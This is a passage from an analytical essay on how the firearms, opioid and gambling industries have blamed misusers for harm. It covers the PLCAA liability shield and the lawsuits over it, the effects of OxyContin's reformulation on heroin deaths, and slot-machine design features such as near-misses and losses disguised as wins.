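The politics have reversed since the 1970s. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that the head of the distillers' trade association defends the law, while the car makers' alliance told regulators that the technology needs much more research. The distillers' position is at least convenient, because a dashboard sensor costs them nothing, while a tax would cost them money. The car makers' doubts are also convenient, but independent researchers share them. In WSLS's *Federal law could require impaired driver detection technology in new vehicles* (2026), Naomi Dunn of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute calls the goal of having the technology in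 cars by 2027 "optimistic at best".

Republican opponents call the device a government "kill switch". Representative Thomas Massie gave the example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet and finds her car has shut itself down. The law does not provide for government remote control, but his example is a fair description of a false positive. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against his attempt to defund the mandate. According to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critical column from late October, NHTSA had still not issued any regulations.

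## Firearms from the 1990s: criminal misuse and the 2005 liability shield

In June 2026, Mark Oliva, spokesman for the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association, said that making gun companies pay for criminal shootings is like charging Ford and the brewer Anheuser-Busch for the harm that drunk drivers do (Stempel, 2026, *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law allowing lawsuits*).

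The comparison is partly right, since no court makes Ford pay for a crash just because a drunk driver caused it in a Ford. But since *Larsen*, Ford can owe money if the car made the injuries worse, and most states let victims sue a bar that served someone who was visibly drunk. In 2005 Congress gave gun companies a liability shield that neither Ford nor Anheuser-Busch has, and some lawmakers have since proposed one for AI developers.

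### The case for blaming the criminal

A pistol works the same way whether a robber shoots a shopkeeper or the shopkeeper shoots the robber. No design change can make the bullet less harmful to only one of them, so it is hard to call the gun defective. A car that crushes its driver's chest, by contrast, has failed at something buyers want from a car, and a collapsible steering column reduces that danger.

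A manufacturer usually sells a gun to a distributor, which sells it to a licensed dealer, who runs a background check and sells it to a customer. The gun may then be stolen or resold privately before it is used in a crime. When Mexico sued gun companies in 2021, the companies counted eight steps between their own acts and a crime in Mexico, according to the Congressional Research Service. They argued that knowing a few customers will commit crimes doesn't make them accomplices, any more than it does the makers of kitchen knives or baseball bats.

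The numbers support the manufacturers up to a point. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that American civilians owned 393 million guns in 2017. In 2023 there were 17,927 gun homicides, or about one for every 22,000 guns, and a manufacturer can't know which guns will be used to kill someone.

The industry also argues that courts should not make gun policy, because Americans have a constitutional right to own guns and voters who want stricter rules can elect legislators to write them.

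All this is a strong answer to anyone who wants manufacturers to pay for every shooting, but a weaker one to a claim that a company sold guns carelessly. For example, a man with a criminal record might pick out five pistols while his girlfriend fills in the forms and pays. This is a straw purchase, in which someone with a clean record buys for someone else, and a dealer who goes along with it has also done wrong.

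### The city lawsuits

New Orleans and Chicago sued the gun industry within weeks of each other in the autumn of 1998, on different legal theories. Suits eventually involved plaintiffs from 30 states.

New Orleans argued that the guns themselves were badly designed because manufacturers had not used technology that would stop anyone except the owner from firing them. Manufacturers could reply that hardly any guns with such technology existed.

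Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors for creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public, such as polluting a river. The city had banned new handguns in 1982, but its residents could buy them in the suburbs, and undercover police officers had found shops that would sell to people who plainly had criminal intentions. Chicago wanted the industry to cover the costs to its police, fire department and public hospital. It had to show that the companies kept supplying an illegal market, not that any gun was defective. But it also had to connect a manufacturer in another state with a shooting in Chicago.

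Most judges were not persuaded by the lawsuits against the gun industry. Louisiana's legislature passed a law to stop the New Orleans suit, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the law in 2001. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out Chicago's case in 2004. Ohio's highest court let Cincinnati's suit go ahead in 2002, but the city later dropped it. In 2003 a federal judge in Brooklyn concluded after a trial that the industry had created a public nuisance, but he dismissed the case because the plaintiff, the civil rights organisation NAACP, lacked standing to sue.

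### Smith & Wesson's agreement and the boycott

Smith & Wesson, the largest American handgun maker, settled with the Clinton administration and several cities in March 2000. It promised to supply locks with its guns, build locks into them within two years, and spend 2 percent of its gun revenue on technology that would recognise the owner. Dealers who sold its guns would have to follow a code of conduct. Among other things, the code would let a customer who bought several handguns take only one home that day and make them wait two weeks for the rest. In return, the government and the cities agreed not to pursue lawsuits against the company.

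Gun owners and the National Rifle Association treated the deal as a betrayal, and many customers and dealers stopped buying from the company. In May 2001 its British owner, Tomkins, sold it for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, an Arizona company that made gun locks, which also took on debts. Tomkins had paid about $112 million for the firm in 1987. Weak handgun sales across the industry in the late 1990s also contributed to the drop in price. The Bush administration didn't enforce the agreement, and no other large manufacturer signed one.

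Ford's customers were mostly indifferent when it advertised safety in 1956 and then stopped, but Smith & Wesson's were hostile, because many saw the locks and dealer rules as gun control by other means. After that, manufacturers were unlikely to adopt such changes without a law or court order that applied to all of them.

### What the 2005 law bars

Congress made such court orders much less likely with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which became law on October 26, 2005. Its sponsor, Senator Larry Craig, said the lawsuits defied common sense and did nothing to curb gun crime. Senator Dianne Feinstein replied that the bill gave the industry "an immunity no other industry in America has today". Supporters feared that a single lost case could bankrupt gun makers. Opponents pointed out that only 57 of 10 million injury suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the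 industry.

The 2005 law, as printed in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, generally bars civil suits against a manufacturer, seller or trade association "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun, ammunition or a component part. It applies whether the plaintiff is a victim, a city or a state, and whether the suit seeks damages, fines or a court order. The law required courts to dismiss pending cases immediately. It lists six exceptions.

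| Exception | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Criminal transfer | A victim can sue someone convicted of handing over a gun knowing that it was for a serious crime |
| Negligent entrustment or negligence per se | A victim can sue a seller who supplied a person likely to misuse the gun, or whose breach of a safety law counts as negligence |
| Predicate exception | A victim can sue a company that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if this was a proximate cause of the harm |
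| Contract or warranty | A buyer can sue over a gun that was not as promised |
| Defect | An injured person can sue over faulty design or manufacture, unless a criminal act caused the shot |
| Attorney General | The federal government can enforce its gun laws |

The 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) allows negligent entrustment suits against sellers who supply a gun to someone they know or should know is likely to use it dangerously. In 2012 Janet Delana called a Missouri gun shop and begged the staff not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold her daughter one two days later, and the daughter killed her father with it. Missouri's Supreme Court held in 2016 that PLCAA barred Delana's ordinary negligence claim but not her negligent entrustment claim.

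The 2005 law's defect exception covers injuries from a defective gun "used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable manner", which would include foreseeable misuse, as in ordinary product liability law. But if a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" caused the gun to fire, judges must treat that act as "the sole proximate cause" of the injury.

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied this limit in *Gustafson v. Springfield* (2025). A 14-year-old had removed the magazine from a pistol, assumed the gun was empty, and killed his 13-year-old friend with the round still in the chamber. The parents argued that the manufacturer should have added a part that stops a pistol from firing without its magazine. The suit failed because the boy had pulled the trigger on purpose and a juvenile court had found him responsible for involuntary manslaughter, even though he hadn't meant to hurt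 anyone. The claim might have survived if the shooter had been too young to commit a crime, such as a three-year-old.

Heinrich assigned a single cause to each factory accident he classified. Congress did the same by statute for these shootings, naming the criminal as the sole cause. The court in *Larsen* had recognized two causes, the driver's mistake and the steering column.

### The predicate exception and the Remington settlement

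Plaintiffs have focused mostly on the predicate exception, which requires a knowing violation of a state or federal "statute applicable to the sale or marketing of the product". Judges disagree about what "applicable" means. Almost any law can apply to a gun company, including a general law against nuisances, so the exception would undo the shield if all of those laws counted.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York and Connecticut, took a middle position in 2008, rejecting a suit New York City had filed in 2000. It held that a statute qualifies for the shield's exception if it expressly regulates guns, if courts have applied it to gun sales, or if it clearly implicates gun sales. New York's general nuisance law met none of these tests. An Indiana appeals court had taken the opposite view in 2007 and let the city of Gary's suit continue. That suit outlasted nearly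 all the others from the 1990s. In 2024, Indiana's legislature passed a law meant to end it.

Lawsuits alleging violations of specific gun laws did better. In 2012 a New York court allowed a suit by a student shot with a handgun from Ohio, where a dealer had sold a trafficker 87 handguns in one transaction. The dealer had broken the Gun Control Act, the main federal law on gun sales, if he had knowingly kept false records of the sale.

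Families of children and staff murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 relied on a broader law, Connecticut's ban on unfair trade practices. They argued that Remington had broken it by marketing the Bushmaster rifle in a way that encouraged its use for "waging war and killing human beings". In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that this law qualified for the exception to the 2005 shield, because consumer protection laws had long governed the marketing of dangerous goods. The court also noted that Congress had written of harm "solely caused" by others, whereas the families claimed that the advertising had helped to cause theirs.

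Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in February 2022. The company had gone through bankruptcy twice and no longer had a business to protect. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of whether the families would have won at trial. They would have had to prove that the marketing influenced the killer, who used a rifle his mother had bought.

### Mexico's suit

Mexico sued seven manufacturers and a distributor for supplying drug cartels with guns. Its government has estimated that smugglers bring 200,000 guns a year into Mexico, though its complaint put the figure at half a million. To get past PLCAA, Mexico argued that the companies had aided and abetted dealers who sold to traffickers illegally, which would be a knowing violation of gun laws.

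The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit on June 5, 2025. Justice Elena Kagan compared two earlier cases, in passages reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). In the 1943 case, the Court found that a mail-order pharmacy was an accomplice. Federal officials had warned the pharmacy that lawbreaking doctors were using it, but it still sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed, with discounts on his largest orders. In the 2023 case, the Court found that social media companies were not accomplices. The companies knew that the terrorist group ISIS used their platforms and failed to remove it, but they gave it no special help.

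Kagan treated the gun companies like the social media companies. She accepted that some dealers sold to traffickers, and that manufacturers knew this and could do more to find those dealers and cut them off. But she reasoned that failing to police independent dealers does not make a manufacturer their accomplice. Mexico also had not named any dealers or explained how manufacturers, who sell to distributors, would know which dealers were crooked.

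The ruling is about who counts as an accomplice, and it leaves legislatures free to impose duties on gun companies directly. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson made this explicit in her concurrence, writing that Congress had wanted to preserve the "primacy of the political branches—both state and federal".

### New York's law

New York's 2021 law requires companies that sell guns in the state to use "reasonable controls and procedures" against unlawful sale and use, and bars them from knowingly or recklessly endangering the public. Its sponsors wrote it to fit the predicate exception in the 2005 federal liability shield.

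NSSF and 14 companies sued before anyone had enforced the law against them. In the Second Circuit's *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025), Judge Eunice Lee ruled that a statute that expressly regulates guns qualifies for the exception, as the court had held in 2008. The industry argued that the exception covers only laws with concrete duties, such as keeping accurate sales records, because those are the examples Congress gave. Lee replied that Congress introduced the examples with "including", so the list is not exhaustive.

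The companies also objected that a plaintiff could win under New York's law without proving a knowing violation or proximate cause. Lee left this question for a later case because the companies were challenging the whole law in advance, which required them to show that it could never be applied validly. She could easily imagine a valid use, such as a suit against a manufacturer that knowingly skipped background checks and sold a gun to a future killer.

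The industry's best argument, made in the National Shooting Sports Foundation's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026), is that a company that has obeyed every other rule can still lose under New York's law if a court later decides its precautions were unreasonable. Cities made the same claim against the industry in the 1990s. If a state can revive those claims by passing a statute, PLCAA protects the industry only in states that choose not to pass one. Judge Dennis Jacobs, who joined the result because the 2008 decision bound him, called the law "nothing short of an attempt to end-run PLCAA".

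But Congress let states write the laws that trigger the exception, and the exception's wording doesn't limit them to narrow laws. The exception also requires a knowing violation, which should protect companies that make an honest mistake, since it is hard to knowingly violate a standard of reasonableness without some warning. How much this protects them will depend on what judges accept as proof.

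On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal. The refusal set no precedent, but it left New York's law in force, and the state counted at least nine states with similar statutes. Survivors of a 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo have sued under New York's law, and the state's attorney general has used it to sue sellers of untraceable gun parts. Everytown Law's *United States Supreme Court Denies Cert in NSSF v. James* (2026), a statement from a gun-control group, says that the companies had predicted ruin and that there is no sign of it five years later. However, few cases have reached judgment.

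The question could still return to the Supreme Court. In a procedural ruling on September 8, 2026, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed NSSF to challenge New Jersey's version (Woolston, 2026, *3rd Circ. Revives Firearm Group's Challenge To NJ Gun Law*). In October, a judge held that PLCAA does not cover magazines, according to *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA* (Knighton, 2026), published on a pro-gun website.

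A U.S. Senate discussion draft, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would close most of these gaps in the 2005 liability shield. It would extend the shield to magazines, override state laws like New York's, bar suits by foreign governments, and limit the predicate exception to laws with "specific and concrete obligations".

### A few dealers and many crime guns

When police recover a gun at a crime scene, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can trace it from the manufacturer to the first retail buyer. ATF reported in 2000 that 1.2 percent of dealers, about 1,020 of 83,200, had sold 57 percent of the guns it traced to active dealers in 1998. About 86 percent of dealers had no guns traced to them.

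A trace does not prove that the dealer did anything wrong. A large, careful shop in a violent city will have more traces than a small rural one, and police don't trace every gun. Still, if criminals alone determined where crime guns came from, changing one shop's practices should make little difference, because they would go to another shop.

Badger Guns & Ammo in Milwaukee stopped selling small, cheap handguns in May 1999, after news reports that it had sold more crime guns than any other shop in the country. Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues found that the number of its guns that police recovered within a year of sale fell by about three-quarters. New crime guns citywide fell by 44 percent, so most of the buyers had not switched to other shops.

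New York City sent undercover buyers to out-of-state dealers in 2006 and sued those who sold to apparent straw purchasers. Many settled and accepted outside monitoring. Webster and Jon Vernick later found that guns from the dealers they studied had become more than 80 percent less likely to turn up in New York crimes. These studies count guns rather than shootings, and a criminal who can't get a new pistol may find an old one. But they show that sellers had some control over a problem the industry blamed on criminals.

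In 2003 Congress restricted ATF's release of trace data, which made such dealers harder to identify. Webster's team found that the flow of new guns from the Milwaukee shop to criminals roughly tripled afterwards. In 2015 a jury ordered the shop's successor to pay nearly $6 million to two police officers wounded with a pistol it had sold to a straw buyer. The Senate draft would probably have blocked their negligent entrustment claim, because it limited such claims to harm done by the person the seller directly supplied with the gun.

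Kagan rejected Mexico's suit partly because Mexico had not named the rogue dealers. Congress's restriction had made the best evidence of who they were hard to get.

### Deaths without a criminal

A larger gap in the industry's account is suicide, which made up 27,300, or 58 percent, of the 46,728 gun deaths in the United States in 2023. Homicides made up 38 percent. Arresting criminals and punishing straw buyers can do almost nothing to prevent suicides.

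Delaying a suicidal person's access to a gun can save their life, because they won't necessarily find another way. Suicidal crises are often brief, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. David Studdert and colleagues followed 26 million Californians for up to 12 years and reported in 2020 that men who owned handguns were more than three times as likely to die by suicide as men who didn't, and women who owned them were about seven times as likely as women who didn't. Some people may buy a gun because they are already suicidal, but about half of the gun suicides among owners came more than a year after the purchase.

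Waiting periods delay every gun purchase, whether or not the buyer intends harm. A 2017 study by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent.

### Locks, personalised guns and redesigned pistols

No federal agency can require safer guns. Congress excluded firearms from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority in the 1970s, so the commission cannot order a recall of firearms, although it can order a recall of toy guns.

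The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) included a modest safety measure that requires licensed dealers to supply a lock or other storage device with each handgun. A lock works only if the owner uses it, like the seat belts of the 1960s. In 2005, David Grossman and colleagues compared homes where a young person had shot himself or someone else with similar gun-owning homes, and found that keeping guns locked was associated with about 73 percent lower odds of such a shooting. Families that lock up their guns may be more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate the effect. Many locks were also easy to defeat. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission tested 32 types in 2001, it could open all but two without the key.

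A personalised gun fires only for people it recognises, for example by fingerprint. Vernick and colleagues examined 117 accidental and undetermined gun deaths and judged in 2003 that personalisation, a loaded-chamber indicator or a magazine safety like the one in *Gustafson* could have prevented 44 percent of them. The same share of the 897 such deaths in 2023 would be about 395, less than 1 percent of all gun deaths. Personalised guns might also deter theft and keep teenagers from using a parent's gun, but they would not stop owners from harming themselves. So few personalised guns have been sold that nobody has measured their effect.

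A badly designed New Jersey law is partly to blame for keeping personalised handguns off the market. Passed in 2002, it said that once such guns were on sale anywhere in the country, the state's dealers would eventually have to sell no other kind of handgun. This gave gun-rights supporters a reason to block the first one, and in 2014 shops in California and Maryland backed away from selling it after protests and threats. In 2019 New Jersey replaced the rule with a requirement that dealers stock at least one personalised handgun.

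Litigation may have had more effect on ordinary pistols. A small illegal device called a switch can make many Glock pistols fire automatically. Chicago sued Glock in 2024 for failing to change the design, and New Jersey sued that December. In October 2025 California banned the sale of easily converted pistols from July 2026, and within days Glock confirmed that it was discontinuing many models and would release a new series. The company gave commercial reasons. It is too early to say whether the new pistols will reduce shootings, and the old ones will stay in use for decades.

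Critics of SIG Sauer's P320 say the pistol can fire when nobody has pulled the trigger. The company offered owners a free upgrade in 2017 after tests showed that the gun could go off when dropped. According to The Western Journal's *New Jersey's Plot to Bankrupt Gun Manufacturers Dealt a Deadly Blow*, SIG Sauer denies that the current design is unsafe and blames reports of unintended shots on "negligent handling" or lies by its opponents. In August 2026, a federal judge in Georgia let a man who had shot himself in the finger pursue his claim (Caulder 2026, *Sig Sauer Can't Slip Suit Alleging Pistols Go Off Accidentally*). When no crime is involved, PLCAA's defect exception works much like ordinary product liability law, and a jury can decide whether the owner or the pistol was at fault.

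### The research Congress stopped

Much of the evidence on firearms is thinner than the evidence on cars. In a 1993 study funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the physician Arthur Kellermann and colleagues reported that people with a gun at home were 2.7 times as likely to be murdered there as similar people without one. Critics replied that people already in danger are more likely to get a gun. The National Rifle Association accused the CDC of campaigning against gun ownership and lobbied Congress to close its injury centre.

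Congress kept the injury prevention centre at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but in 1996 it barred the centre from using its money to "advocate or promote gun control". The rule became known as the Dickey Amendment after its sponsor, Representative Jay Dickey. Congress also cut the centre's budget by $2.6 million, exactly what the centre had spent on gun research the year before. The rule did not forbid research, but officials who had just lost that money were unlikely to test its limits. In 2011 Congress extended the rule to the National Institutes of Health. David Stark and Nigam Shah compared federal research spending on gun violence with spending on other causes of death, and calculated that between 2004 and 2015 gun violence received 1.6 percent of the funding its death toll would predict.

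Dickey later regretted his amendment's effect on research and called for the research to resume. In 2018 Congress stated that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, and for 2020 it provided $25 million, split between the CDC and NIH. That was the first dedicated money in more than 20 years, and Congress renewed it annually. The CDC staff cuts of April 2025 affected the injury centre, which runs the agency's share of the grants. The Trump administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have abolished the centre.

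## Opioids and gambling machines from 1996: the addicted customer as the problem

In 1996 the drug company Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, and American casino companies founded the National Center for Responsible Gaming to fund research on problem gambling. The people harmed were mostly the industries' own customers, so neither industry could blame criminals who attacked strangers, as gun makers did. Both said their product was safe for nearly everyone and blamed the harm on a minority who abused it or couldn't control themselves.

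### Purdue and the "abusers"

OxyContin is a painkiller made of oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. The pills released their dose over 12 hours, so Purdue could put 10 to 80 milligrams in each, compared with 2.5 to 10 in Percocet, an older oxycodone brand. Anyone who crushed a pill got the whole dose at once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless let Purdue state on the first label that slow absorption was believed to make abuse less likely. OxyContin's yearly sales rose from $44.8 million in 1996 to $1.5 billion in 2003.

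In 2001 a federal prosecutor reported 59 deaths from OxyContin in a single state. Richard Sackler, Purdue's president, told executives that it "could have been far worse", according to a court filing by Massachusetts. In an email that year he wrote, "We have to hammer on the abusers in every way possible," and called them "the culprits and the problem". CT Mirror (2019) reports that in another email, which Connecticut's attorney general made public, Sackler described abusers as "victimizers" rather than victims. His correspondent wrote that abusers who died had made their choice. Lawyers suing Purdue selected these extracts.

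Purdue put this more politely in its leaflets for doctors and patients. The Massachusetts Attorney General quotes a 2008 guide for doctors, which said that addiction "is not caused by drugs" but arises when a susceptible person is exposed to them, "most commonly through abuse". Another publication Purdue distributed said only a small minority of people seeking treatment might not be "reliable or trustworthy". A doctor who believed this would look for untrustworthy patients instead of monitoring the dose and length of treatment for the others.

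The claim that addiction was rare rested partly on a 1980 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine. It reported four well-documented cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who had received an opioid, which is weak evidence about people who take the pills at home for months. A 2015 review led by Kevin Vowles put the rate of addiction among patients taking opioids for chronic pain at 8 to 12 percent. That is a minority, as Purdue said, but a large one, and it includes people who followed their doctor's instructions.

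In May 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading the public about the risk of addiction and paid more than $600 million. When Massachusetts sued over the company's later conduct, Purdue Pharma (2019) replied that the state had failed to show this conduct caused the harm. It also told WBUR (2019) that its medicines made up less than 2 percent of opioid prescriptions. The state had counted 671 people who filled prescriptions for Purdue opioids and later died of an opioid overdose, but that count alone doesn't establish which drug killed them. Purdue's 2 percent figure is also misleading, because its pills were so strong. OxyContin made up 3 percent of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012 but close to 20 percent of the oxycodone by strength.

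### The pill that would not crush

Purdue also changed the product. Less than six months after its guilty plea, it asked the FDA to approve a version of OxyContin that was hard to crush or dissolve. The new pill turned gummy under pressure, so it was difficult to snort or inject. Purdue stopped shipping the old version on August 5, 2010, without public notice, and four days later began shipping only the new one, at the same price.

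The change addressed the problem through design, but it assumed the same division between patients and abusers as the emails did. The new pill contained the same drug in the same doses, so a patient who swallowed it as directed was as likely to become addicted as before. People who were already addicted still craved opioids.

The new design reduced OxyContin misuse, as intended. Self-reported misuse fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014, but heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people over the same period. In one survey of OxyContin users in drug treatment, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 percent of those had switched to heroin. Only 3 percent of those surveyed had stopped abusing drugs altogether.

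A survey of people in treatment can't explain a national trend, and police were closing "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions freely, at about the same time. Economists therefore looked for patterns in when and where people died.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible break in the trend of monthly heroin deaths between 2004 and 2014. The best fit was September 2010, the month after the reformulation. They ran the same test on shipments of seven other opioids and found no significant downturn in that quarter, which counts against a general crackdown as the cause.

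Evans and his colleagues also grouped the states by how common oxycodone and heroin were before 2010. Where both were common, heroin deaths rose fast enough after the switch to the new pill to double in about a year and a half. Deaths from heroin and other opioids combined grew more slowly in the other three groups of states and showed no clear break in the country as a whole. They concluded that each opioid death the new pill prevented had been replaced by a heroin death.

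*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares states with high and low rates of OxyContin misuse. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common. Before 2010, heroin deaths were at nearly the same level and on the same trend in both groups of states. Afterwards they rose most in the high-misuse states. For each percentage point by which the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Applied to the whole country, this estimate would attribute up to 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the reformulation. Total overdose deaths did not change.

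Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the same states to 2017 and found later harm instead of the benefit that might have come from fewer people starting on a pill that was hard to abuse. Deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid that reached the illegal market from about 2013, rose most where OxyContin misuse had been highest. A state that had been one standard deviation more exposed to the change (about a quarter of a percentage point more misuse) had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017, when the national rate was about 22. The number of people entering treatment for the first time did not fall in the exposed states.

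### The argument over generic pills

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, a preprint by Zhang and Guth (2021), is the main dissent. They used sales records, obtained by the Washington Post through the courts, that show the maker of every pill sold from 2006 to 2014. By 2006 other companies sold more than three times as much oxycodone after adjusting for dose, although earlier researchers had assumed that OxyContin dominated the market. In metropolitan areas with a lot of OxyContin misuse, buyers replaced about 68 percent of the lost OxyContin with generic oxycodone, which still crushed easily.

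When Zhang and Guth included generic oxycodone in their analysis, it predicted heroin deaths and OxyContin did not, and the rise wasn't statistically significant until 2012. When they left generic oxycodone out, they reproduced the earlier result. They concluded that the reformulation had no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths.

Alpert's team and Powell and Pacula had tried to rule this out by controlling for misuse of painkillers in general, but that does not control for generic oxycodone specifically, because the category includes weaker drugs. Zhang and Guth, however, had no direct local measure of misuse and built one by combining state surveys with local sales, so some of their result may come from their method. Their account also doesn't easily explain why heroin deaths turned upward in exactly the month after the switch.

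*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) partly reconciles the two accounts by finding that some users switched from OxyContin to another legal pill before turning to heroin. Sales of Opana ER, another strong slow-release opioid that people could crush, roughly doubled in the 18 months after August 2010 and replaced about 41 percent of the fall in OxyContin. Its maker, Endo, introduced a crush-resistant version in February 2012, and a second wave of switching to heroin followed in the states where Opana ER had been popular.

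FDA advisers reviewed the evidence in September 2020 and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020), thought it impossible to separate the new pill's effect from everything else happening at the time. That is too pessimistic about the heroin deaths, whose timing and geography both fit an effect of the new pill, but it is fair about the exact share of deaths the pill caused. Nobody in this dispute has found that the new pill reduced overdose deaths overall. A driver given a collapsible steering column doesn't go looking for a rigid one, but an addicted person who can't use one drug has a strong reason to find another. Graham and colleagues recommend directing such people to methadone and buprenorphine, opioids that doctors use to treat addiction, when a company changes its pill.

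In Canada, Purdue withdrew the old OxyContin in 2012, as its patent was expiring, and six other companies began making generic versions. A law requiring all such pills to resist crushing would have kept the ordinary generics off the market. Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, studied the parliamentary debates on such a law and found that its supporters increasingly spoke of "misuse, abuse, and diversion", separating legitimate patients from abusers. Purdue's brochures called its new crush-resistant pill "far safer", with a note in small print that the clinical significance had not yet been established. The last bill to require crush resistance failed in 2017.

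### The Reno model

The gambling industry's equivalent of the trustworthy patient is the responsible gambler. Three psychologists, Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer, set out the theory in 2004 in *A Science-Based Framework for Responsible Gambling*, which became known as the Reno model. Its starting principle is that individuals should decide for themselves whether to gamble, and that they need accurate information to decide properly. It assumes that safe levels of gambling exist, that gambling brings benefits as well as harms, and that some people who have had gambling problems can return to controlled play. Under the model, operators, governments and health services should therefore inform everyone and offer treatment to those who need it.

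There is a reasonable case for this model. Most people who play a slot machine on holiday lose what they expected to lose and go home, and a government that restricts them to protect others should show that the restriction works. But the model requires no particular scrutiny of the machine as long as players know the odds. Linda Hancock and Garry Smith argued in 2017 that regulators had adopted it as a substitute for consumer protection.

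Critics also pointed to the researchers' funding. Shaffer's group at Harvard received grants from the National Center for Responsible Gaming, and Blaszczynski and Ladouceur had also worked with industry funding. The three later compared industry-funded studies of responsible gambling with others and reported no significant difference in their results. They had a stake in the question, and their comparison could not detect bias in the choice of subject, because a casino association can fund honest research on gamblers' brains for decades and never fund a study of reel speed.

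For years, gambling operators in Britain paid for research and treatment through voluntary donations, mostly to the charity GambleAware. The government replaced the donations with a compulsory levy in April 2025. A fifth of the levy goes to research that the operators do not commission.

### What the machine does

The anthropologist Natasha Schüll spent years in Las Vegas interviewing machine gamblers and the people who design, market and install the machines. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), she describes players who gambled to stay in what they called the "zone", a state in which time, money and worries dropped away, rather than to win. Some found a big win annoying because it interrupted them. Designers measured success by "time on device". Many of the gamblers she interviewed had sought help for their addiction, so her fieldwork doesn't show how common the experience is, but it does show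 that designers and the heaviest players both wanted continuous play. Critics of phone apps have since borrowed her account.

Three features get most of the blame, starting with speed. Ladouceur and Serge Sévigny randomly assigned 43 people to a video lottery game that took 5 or 15 seconds a round. Those on the faster game played more rounds and were worse at estimating how many they had played, but the speed didn't affect their concentration or their control over time and money. The players were occasional gamblers, who are the least likely to lose control. In a 2018 review, Andrew Harris and Mark Griffiths found that gamblers generally preferred faster games and problem gamblers found them especially exciting.

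Near-misses are losing spins that look almost like wins. On older slot machines with mechanical reels, software picks the result from a longer "virtual" reel, so the manufacturer can make the jackpot symbol rare and the blanks beside it common. Suppose a reel has 22 visible stops and 64 virtual ones, of which one is the jackpot and 12 belong to the two neighbouring blanks. The jackpot symbol will then stop just above or below the line 12 times, on average, for each time it lands on it, compared with twice on an ordinary reel. With three such reels, the jackpot comes up once in 262,144 spins (64 × 64 × 64), though a player counting the visible stops would guess once in 10,648 (22 × 22 × 22).

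Luke Clark and colleagues reported in 2009 that near-misses felt worse than other losses, yet made volunteers more eager to keep playing when they had chosen the symbol themselves. Brain scans showed that near-misses activated some of the same regions as wins. In a 2003 experiment by Denis Côté, Ladouceur and others, people who had seen near-misses played about a third more games before quitting. But in 2020 Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues reviewed the literature, ran their own tests on pigeons and people, and found no sign that near-misses prolong play, so the effect on behaviour is doubtful even if the effect on feelings is real.

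The evidence is more consistent for losses disguised as wins. A player might stake £1 by betting 5p on each of 20 lines. If one line pays 30p, he has lost 70p, but the machine plays the lights and music of a win. Mike Dixon and colleagues measured the sweat response of 40 novices in 2010 and found that it was about the same after these losses as after real wins, and smaller after ordinary losses. In a later experiment, players counted most of the disguised losses as wins when they heard the usual music, but recognised them as losses when they heard a negative sound. This is a problem for the Reno model, which relies on an informed player, because the machine gives that player false information every few spins.

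Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers supplied about 40 percent of the money spent on gaming machines, with a plausible range of 22 to 60 percent. The range is wide because people don't remember their losses accurately. Even at the low end, an operator would lose more than a fifth of its machine income if all its problem gamblers stopped playing, so companies that fund "responsible gambling" programmes have little reason to want them to succeed completely.

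### The price of an hour

How much a game costs depends on three numbers:

expected loss per hour = spins per hour × stake × house edge

The house edge is the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average. A slot game advertised as returning 96 percent has an edge of 4 percent. At one spin every 2.5 seconds, a player makes 1,440 spins an hour. At £5 a spin, the player stakes £7,200 in that hour, mostly by betting the same money repeatedly, and loses £288 on average.

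| Game | Stake | Time per spin | House edge | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online slot | £5 | 2.5 seconds | 4% | £288 |
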